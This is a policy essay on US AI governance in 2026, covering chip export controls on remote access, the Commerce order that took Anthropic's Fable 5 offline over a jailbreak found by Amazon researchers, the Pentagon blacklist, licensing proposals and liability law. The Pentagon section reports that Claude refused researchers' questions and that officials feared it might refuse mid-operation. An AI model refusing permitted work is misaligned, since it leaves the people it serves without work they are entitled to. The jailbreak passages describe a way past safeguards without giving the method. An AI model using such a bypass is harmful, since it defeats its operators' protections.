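BIS changed this with an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule is meant to "prevent certain foreign actors from leveraging advanced computing power based on U.S. technology", as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. These places include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

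The number of chips this allows depends on their speed.

| Chip | Peak 16-bit operations per second | TPP per chip | Chips that fit within 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 989 trillion | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 trillion | 36,000 | 333 |

The 759th H100 would trigger the licence requirement. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, rounds this to 760, and The Vanguard USA repeats TechCrunch's figure of about 750.

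This is a very small cluster by the standards of frontier AI. At 40% of their top speed, 758 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 100 days, which is about a quarter of the European Union's threshold for extra duties and less than a hundredth of the 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the earlier example run. The servers would draw only about one megawatt, so satellites would be little help in finding them, and BIS relies on paperwork instead. Exporters must find out how a data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the operator can't or won't tell them, BIS presumes that the exporters knew about the forbidden use. BIS also adds together the chips at connected sites that work as one pool, so operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing chips among them.

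The rule also affects chips already in place. An operator needs a licence if it starts serving restricted customers after the chips arrive (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions", which matter most to operators planning to buy more American chips. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt. Lenders may also put pressure on operators, since Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that a delayed licence could hold up a project and reduce the value of their collateral.

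The rule also addresses diversion, in which chips sold to a permitted buyer end up with a forbidden one. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. BIS also made it harder for chip factories to clear advanced chips for Chinese designers based on their own certification. That change affects even companies that have nothing to do with China. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers that don't yet have official approval.

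The rule may not survive a legal challenge in its present form. BIS claims that its 2023 rule already controlled some remote access, because it required a licence for chips "for an entity" based in China. BIS says this phrase always covered Chinese companies that rented more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it wants companies that read the phrase more narrowly to report their own violations. Its guidance of May 2026 had told exporters that Chinese-owned companies abroad needed licences to receive chips (summarised in Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026). But receiving a chip differs from renting time on one, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past rentals "contestable".

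BIS also weakened its case by supporting the proposed Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the export-control statute to cover remote access. WilmerHale point out that the agency seemed to assume it needed a new law. A data-centre operator that sued would presumably ask why BIS had requested a power it now claims to have had for years. The act would remove most of the doubt about future rentals, but not about penalties for past ones.

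### What the evidence says about China's compute

Nobody outside China knows exactly how much advanced compute Chinese companies have, because the companies don't publish full inventories and smuggled chips go unreported. ChinaTalk uses a supply model to estimate the total, and the model has remote access providing about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. In April, ChinaTalk had put the share at more than a third. The lower figure comes from a new version of the model, so the difference may reflect a change of method more than a change in how much compute Chinese companies rent.

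Rented chips matter more for the most advanced models because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips do. When ChinaTalk counts only compute that China can use to train such models, the rented share rises to a third, the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. This suggests that Chinese-made chips add to the national total but are still a poor substitute for Nvidia's at the frontier, and that the controls on chip sales left a very large gap until November 2026.

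Indirect evidence suggests that Chinese developers are getting access to the newest chips. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, who found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The developers can't legally buy these chips, so they must have rented or smuggled them. The analysis can't show how much of their access came from each route, and traces in a finished model are weaker evidence than a delivery record.

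Procurement records provide firmer evidence, but about far fewer chips. AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation into Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to the Chinese military and has been on an American trade blacklist since 2001. The January rules on H200 sales left the restrictions on the university in place, but in October 2026 it bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier for about $61,500 each. Other universities with defence links bought or rented restricted chips in the same way. Two chips are too few to train a frontier model, but the purchase shows how hard it is to sell chips to a country while keeping them from its armed forces.

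Chinese models follow closely behind American ones, as critics of the controls often point out, but this short lag does not by itself show that the controls failed. The lag might have been shorter without them, and even a large shortage of compute can produce a short lag. Suppose that American developers quadruple their training compute every year and that Chinese developers use theirs equally well. A Chinese developer with half as much compute would be six months behind, one with a quarter would be a year behind, and one with a sixteenth would be two years behind.

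Followers also have advantages that chip controls don't affect. They can read published research, copy methods that others have shown to work, and train their models on the outputs of American models. Some of the compute behind recent Chinese models was rented, so those models are weak evidence of what their developers could have done if the controls had covered renting from the start. Comparing only each country's best model also leaves out much of what compute is used for. A company short of chips may still train one excellent model but have too little compute left to run it for millions of customers or to try out many new ideas.

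None of this proves that the controls worked. A long lag could equally come from a lack of money or experienced staff, and a supporter who explains away every strong Chinese model makes the claim untestable. A better test would compare how much Chinese developers can train and run before and after a rule that BIS enforces. The remote-access rule offers such a test. If compute grows fourfold a year, losing a third of its frontier-usable compute would set China back by about three and a half months. ChinaTalk's headline figure is six months, which could reflect slower assumed growth or the inclusion of capacity that Chinese companies would have rented later. Even six months would be useful to a government that wanted its own armed forces to get a capability first, or time to repair software before foreign hackers had a stronger model.

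### A rule needs someone to enforce it

Axios reported, citing six sources, that Trump approved action in May, August and November 2026 against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but that the Commerce Department had not carried it out. According to AI Policy Daily's summary, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, confronted Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, over his department's resistance at a meeting on 5 November. The companies under discussion included Megaspeed, based in Singapore. The secretaries of defence and state and the trade representative reportedly sided with Bessent, while Lutnick warned that the controls would start a trade war with China. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick.

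The account depends on unnamed officials, some of whom probably opposed Lutnick in the argument, but it fits with how the remote-access rule appeared. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Treasury and the National Security Council could write the rule, but BIS still has to process the licences and pursue violations.

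BIS has a lot of freedom in applying the rule. It will decide applications from data centres case by case, and ChinaTalk notes that the rule doesn't specify which factors will count. The agency expects only about a hundred more applications a year. If it approved most of them, China would keep much of its rented compute without any change to the rule. ChinaTalk also considers enforcement uncertain because Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang within about two weeks of his resignation on 12 November.

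The United States has also given up controls in trade negotiations. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to foreign businesses at least half owned by them. It suspended this "Affiliates Rule" for a year from 10 November, after talks in which China agreed to suspend its own restrictions on exports of rare earths and magnets (Blank Rome, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, 2025). China had this leverage because American industry depends on its minerals, much as Chinese developers depend on American chip designs. A government that bargains with a control has to be willing to give it up, which makes the control less reliable for keeping a dangerous capability out of foreign hands.

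### Little pressure on developers at home

Chip export controls mainly serve the first of the three purposes set out at the start, keeping a capability from certain users. They probably delay Chinese developers and raise their costs, but less so when officials permit large sales or neglect enforcement. Supporters in Congress describe a similar aim. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule would help protect America's lead in the AI race.

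The controls also slow development, but only for the countries they target. If American developers fear losing their lead, a larger lead might make them more willing to pause, or it might equally make them more confident about going faster.

American developers get favourable treatment under these rules. The conditions for H200 sales include a promise that production for China will not use up factory capacity that American customers need. In the five countries with new licence requirements, an American company can still receive chips if the exporter reports the shipments. The remote-access rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI can add chips at home without asking BIS. ChinaTalk points out that a Chinese company could for now rent chips in Virginia too, though it expects BIS to deal with this.

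American developers face some new work abroad. BIS reads "for an entity" broadly enough to include a foreign data centre whose customer supplies advanced models to a Chinese-owned company. A developer that serves customers from such a data centre will have to know who those customers are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that Trump has talked about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, but there is no clear policy so far. These burdens would affect where a developer puts its machines and whom it serves, but they would not require it to test a model before release.

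The abandoned diffusion rule came closer to making developers careful. Its control on weights would have required American developers to get permission before storing their most capable unpublished models in most foreign countries, and companies seeking broad authorisation to build data centres abroad would have had to meet security requirements. The November rule removed both the control on weights and the special authorisation for data centres. Export law can still affect models a developer is already running, as Anthropic's customers found in the summer of 2026. But the remaining chip rules govern who receives computing power, and a developer can comply with them fully while being careless with what it builds.

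## Can a government license a model or order it switched off?

In June 2026 the US government extended its use of export law from chips to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours both were offline worldwide. Anthropic had released them three days earlier, on 9 June. They ran on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

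### The order and the shutdown

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Its main demand was that the company get an "individually-validated license" before sending either model abroad or giving any foreign person access to it, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary.

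The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to cut off "all users in all regions", LBC reports. Anthropic's older models kept running.

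The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something that its safeguards should prevent. Researchers at Amazon had found one for Fable 5, and their report on it reached the government. The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was and about what happened next.

In the government's account, Anthropic kept selling a model after a trusted partner had shown that a jailbreak could get past its safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In Sacks's version, the administration imposed export controls reluctantly, as a last resort. An unnamed official described a similar sequence in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and added that the model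 had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. On the night of the order, the company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic said that if such findings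 were generally grounds for recalling a product, in this case one used by hundreds of millions of people, new releases would halt across the industry.

Anthropic's claim about severity has better support, because the company named the models it had tested and other researchers could try to repeat the comparison, while the government has described the danger only in general terms. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The government has better support for its claim that it first asked for a voluntary withdrawal. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted such requests.

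Amazon's role is harder to judge. The Wall Street Journal reported that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the order, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Kessler would not confirm or deny this to Congress, but he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". Amazon stood to lose from a shutdown because it owns shares in Anthropic, rents it computing capacity and resells its models, but it also has competing models. Whatever Amazon's motive, a supplier can help bring about a shutdown by reporting a problem to the government, without breaking its own contract.

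### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick, while Amodei took a "hands-off role" to reduce friction, according to Fortune (2026).

The first concession came on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. According to Bove, the list had over 100 organisations, all American companies or federal agencies. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. In the letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For those few days the United States had something very close to a licensing system for one model, with one official deciding who could use it.

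Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked request to an older model. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. By Anthropic's summary, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That account seems at odds with the government's claim that the old safeguards justified a recall.

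The company also made four commitments for the future:

- It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

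Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* quotes Lutnick as writing that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the company also agreed to help develop standards for future models and to report malicious activity to the government.

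The order therefore did more to change a developer's precautions than any of the chip rules, although its legal form was a control on foreign access. The clearest evidence is the new classifier, which Anthropic trained in response to the report behind the order. The commitments are weaker evidence because, as Anthropic acknowledges, some continue work it was already doing. The gain in public safety is also uncertain. If weaker models could do everything the jailbreak allowed, attackers lost very little when Anthropic blocked it.

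Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks. It scores them on how far they take the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work is needed to turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could find them. By Anthropic's account of the facts, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion. With a shared scale, both sides would have known which facts to argue about, though the scale would not have settled them.

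### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter, the same instrument that had stopped Nvidia's H20 sales in 2025. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule usually needs. Commerce normally uses these letters to stop sales to particular foreign buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national.

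For the order to be lawful, giving someone access to Fable 5 had to count as an export. That is easiest to argue when a company sends a controlled item out of the country. But the law also recognises a "deemed export", in which a company shares controlled technology or source code with a foreigner who is already in the United States. Legally, this counts as sending it to the country the foreigner comes from. For example, if a Chinese engineer in California reads the secret design of a controlled machine, her employer may need a licence, just as if it had sent the design to China.

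Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that Commerce might be controlling.

| Possible export | Who would lose access | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous outputs, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who would receive them | Safeguards may already block these outputs, so a ban on all use is hard to justify |
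| Any use of the running model | All foreign users and employees | Export law has not traditionally covered software used over a network |

Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face. It applies most clearly to the weights, but controlling them would mainly shut out foreign researchers at Anthropic, including some who might be needed to fix the flaw. Outputs could count as technology if they contain information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. But to ban all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop those outputs, a point the two sides disputed.

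*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is more sceptical. The deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item, or having potential access to it, is not necessarily a release. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends questions and gets answers but never sees the weights, the design or the source code. In that respect, using the model resembles renting chips, which BIS had treated as outside its rules.

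Commerce could reply that a foreign company can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign developers of doing this. The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes, with a lot of effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover that version. The comparison helps with the wording of the rule but is less convincing about the danger, because developers could copy a model's abilities this way without recovering its weights.

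The provisions that Lutnick cited also fit his order awkwardly. One concerns uses by the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but his order covered citizens of every foreign country. Another lets an agency impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce could not easily rely on an existing listing for model weights either, because the listing came from the diffusion rule, which the administration had abandoned. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, but Congress has barred the president from using it to restrict "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover use over a network.

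Anthropic did not test any of this in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reports. Legion argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left little for the judge to cancel, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the legal question. A government can get what it wants from a legally doubtful order if the company loses less by negotiating than by waiting for a ruling.

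### The Pentagon's blacklist

Anthropic did sue over an earlier government action. The Pentagon had wanted it to drop two limits on military use of Claude. *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* (Beck, 2026) identifies these as limits on autonomous lethal warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. A supply-chain risk is, roughly, a supplier whose products might let someone sabotage or manipulate government systems.

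The government used two different statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Anthropic won in California, where Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the first designation was unlawful and that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. She permanently blocked the broader measures. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she wrote that the record behind the government's measures "is slim". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate".

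On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute at issue in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation by "any person". The majority concluded that the second statute does not require malicious intent, but the dissenting judge thought it did. The majority also accepted the government's fear that Claude might refuse a task in the middle of a military operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence for this was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency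 and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use.

The two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin found that it was punishing Anthropic for speaking out, whereas the D.C. Circuit's majority saw "no causal connection" with the company's public statements and attributed the government's action to the failed contract talks, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

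The second designation therefore remains in force. The Pentagon can order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from work they do for it, but according to Mondaq, they don't have to do so until a contracting officer tells them in writing. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

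Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), a Romanian report, points out that this is the company's own estimate. The loss evidently did not prevent Anthropic's record share sale in November.

A blacklist works much like a large customer's boycott, except that the customer can make its other suppliers join in. The Pentagon used it to get a developer to remove restrictions. Three months later, the Commerce Department demanded stronger safeguards from the same company. Direct power over a developer can make it more or less careful, depending on what the official in charge wants.

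### Voluntary review, with a threat

On 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out, Trump had already signed an executive order that called for a gentler process, titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It tells federal agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers share frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release. Developers and officials would also choose "trusted partners" for early access, according to S&P Global (2026).

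Kessler suggested to Congress in July that developers had less choice than the word "voluntary" implies. According to S&P Global, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's procedure. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the order had in practice created compulsory licensing. Besides the Fable case, he cites OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which seemed at the time to be available only to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Axios reported in June that OpenAI called such reviews unsustainable.

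Two cases in one month are good evidence that the administration could hold up a release without a licensing law. They don't show that developers will always comply, or that reviewing a model early will prevent a later recall. Anthropic says it had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute before launch, but the order still came.

### What a licensing law might contain

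Two days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory testing of frontier models by independent experts. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If they showed unacceptable risks, he wrote, the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" (as quoted by Rozenshtein). He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

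Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has instead proposed an industry regulator modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Such a regulator could hire specialists and update its tests faster than a legislature can change a law, but the companies it supervises might gain too much influence over it. On a Lawfare podcast about a FINRA-style body, the host said the White House might be about to create one, and the guest Vinh Nguyen argued for independent evaluations and more input from people outside the labs and the government.

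Neither of those proposals settles what happens inside a company before it wants to release anything. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by Just Security, that law can constrain development as well as deployment, in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Constraints on development would matter for a model that a developer uses only internally, or whose weights a spy steals before launch, because a release licence would come too late for either.

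Other proposals deal with how officials should use the power. Third Way, a think tank, would give defenders of critical infrastructure first access to a new model. It would also make any decision to block a model temporary and, where possible, reversible. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to set standards with penalties that are not "subject to political whims".

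Under Amodei's version of these rules, an independent assessor would have reviewed Amazon's report first in the Fable case. Third Way's version would have given the order an end date, where Lutnick wrote "until further notice". Neither would have guaranteed a better decision. If the assessor had needed a month to study a dangerous flaw, the model would have stayed on sale for that month unless the law also allowed a short emergency suspension.

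An American licensing law might also face a First Amendment challenge, because courts have not settled whether a model's code or answers count as protected speech. If either does, the law would be more likely to survive the challenge with clear criteria, quick decisions, a right of appeal and a requirement that the government justify any refusal.

### Favouritism, silence and borders

Critics of this kind of power worry that officials will use it against companies they dislike, and Anthropic's treatment gives them good reason to. Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company. When Commerce acted in June, Hegseth celebrated, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Kessler told Congress that no other department had to approve the letter, whereas several would have to approve an ordinary licence application. The limits on GPT-5.6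 and the speed with which Lutnick gave way count somewhat against the idea that Commerce was only pursuing Anthropic. The evidence of favouritism is therefore stronger for the Pentagon than for Commerce.

A statute would help only if judges enforced it. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic under a statute but skipped steps that the law required first, and the D.C. Circuit called this a harmless error. A licensing law that let courts defer so heavily to claims about national security would leave officials almost as free as they were in June.

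Companies may also keep quiet about flaws if a report can take a product off the market. Developers might look less hard for problems, and partners like Amazon might hesitate to write them down. So far Anthropic has instead promised to tell the government more and invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks. But it made its promises to officials while trying to get its models back, and nobody can count the reports that people decide not to write. Mandatory outside testing would reduce the problem because developers could not opt out. An agreed severity scale would also help, if companies could be confident that reporting a minor flaw would not take their main product off the market.

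Software's lack of a physical border matters less when people use a model over a network, because the developer controls access. Anthropic could turn Fable 5 off worldwide in an evening, including on Amazon's cloud. Owning the data centres would not have helped it resist, so this lever works as well on Google, which owns its own, as on a developer that rents them. The main difficulty was that Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreigners, so it couldn't cut off only them.

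The limits of a country's jurisdiction matter more once developers abroad have the same capability. Lutnick's letter had no effect on Kimi K2.7, which, according to Anthropic's evidence, could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done. The letter did affect allied governments, some of which had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". If allies respond by building their own models or buying them elsewhere, an American order will switch off a smaller share of the models the world uses.

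## Do lawsuits, fines and statutory duties change what developers do?

Anthropic obeyed Lutnick's order within hours because it had no real choice. Liability and fines leave a developer free to choose, but they change what it can expect to pay if it is careless. In the simplest theory, a company takes a precaution when

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × probability that the company has to pay × damages

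Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on extra tests that would cut the chance of a $100 million harm from 10% to 5%. The tests would prevent $5 million of expected harm, so they are worth doing for society as a whole. If courts always made the developer pay for the harm, the tests would save it $5 million in expected damages, and it would run them. If victims won only three cases in ten, the tests would save it $1.5 million, and it would skip them. Many victims never sue, and others can't prove what caused their injury, so the probability of having to pay matters as much as the size of the award.

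### Harms too big to pay for

Most injury claims rely on negligence, so the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm even if it was careful. American law applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that courts should treat frontier AI development the same way.

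The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most for precautions that a court can't easily judge. In a negligence case, a jury might have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have tested for another month, and the developer knows far more about that than the jurors do. Strict liability lets the developer decide how long to test and makes it pay for any harm the model causes. It also gives the developer a reason to consider not releasing a model at all, since even a careful release leaves some risk. The drawback is that a company may hold back useful products because it would pay for all the harm they caused but could charge for only part of the good they did.

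Neither liability rule works well when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and insurance, and its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. A $200 million safety programme would halve the risk, preventing $500 million of expected harm. But the developer can pay at most $50 billion, so its expected payment is $50 million and the programme would save it only $25 million. It would refuse the programme even under strict liability with courts that never made a mistake. Weil explains in Noema that once a harm is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much bigger it gets.

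Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making developers pay some of the damages for a catastrophe in advance, since they could not pay them afterward. Courts can already award punitive damages on top of a victim's compensation when conduct is especially bad. Weil would also have courts award them when a smaller accident, which the developer can pay for, reveals that it risked causing a much larger one that it could never pay for.

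In the example, suppose that the same weakness in the model also creates a 10% chance of a $10 million accident. The expected catastrophic harm that the developer could not pay for is 0.001 × $950 billion, or $950 million. Only one in ten developers in this position would have the accident, so the court would have to charge that one ten times as much, or $9.5 billion. The developer's total expected payment would then be about $1 billion. If the safety programme halved both risks, it would save the developer about $500 million, so the developer would be willing to spend $200 million on it.

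American courts would be unlikely to allow such an award today, because it is 950 times the compensation and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil accepts in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law greatly limits punitive damages and requires proof of negligence. He is confident about that description but calls his proposed changes to the law much more controversial.

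Developers might also respond by preventing the small accidents and ignoring the risk of catastrophe. A $50 million filter that stopped nine in ten of the small accidents but did nothing about the larger risk would save the developer about $856 million, so the developer would buy it. After that, the $200 million safety programme would save only about $73 million more, and the developer would refuse it. The public would be as exposed to the catastrophe as before, and would have lost most of the early warnings. Weil acknowledges this problem and replies that the size of an award should depend heavily on how far preventing that type of accident would also reduce the larger risk. The principle is sensible, but to apply it a court would have to estimate, from a single accident, the probability of something that has never happened.

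Some catastrophes might also happen without a smaller accident first, so courts would have no earlier case in which to award the damages. In a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil adds that a company's progress may push its rivals to move faster and take less care, and that making the company pay for the harm those rivals then cause would be neither appropriate nor feasible.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should be the main way of governing frontier AI. He says it addresses the basic problem directly because it makes developers bear risks that they now impose on others. He was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mostly as a "gap-filler" until agencies can regulate the industry. Weil's argument holds for harms a company can pay for. For larger harms, it depends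 on reforms that courts and legislatures have not made, so the gap-filler view seems closer to what liability can do at present.

### Who would insure it?

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with the minimum cover rising as a model's dangerous capabilities increase, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. If the developer in the example had to buy another $200 billion of cover, victims could collect up to $250 billion. The premium would be at least $200 million. Halving the risk would then save the developer about $125 million instead of $25 million, partly through a lower premium. That saving is still less than the cost of the programme, but much closer to it.

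The benefit of insurance depends on the insurer being able to tell a careful developer from a careless one. If it can't, both pay the same premium, and insurance weakens the incentive to be careful because someone else pays for the accident. Insurers usually judge risk from past claims, and AI catastrophes have no such record. Some insurers are moving away from the risk altogether. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses from the data company Verisk that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. A developer without cover has to pay for accidents out of its own assets, which may make it more careful about ordinary ones but leaves victims of a very large one with less compensation.

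### The chatbot cases

The largest group of injury suits against AI companies concerns chatbots and suicide, self-harm or violence. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had rehired them in a $2.7 billion deal. Character.AI was not a frontier developer, but this case has gone further than most.

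In the autumn of 2025, Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026, it and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The agreement was only "in principle" and its terms were secret, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*.

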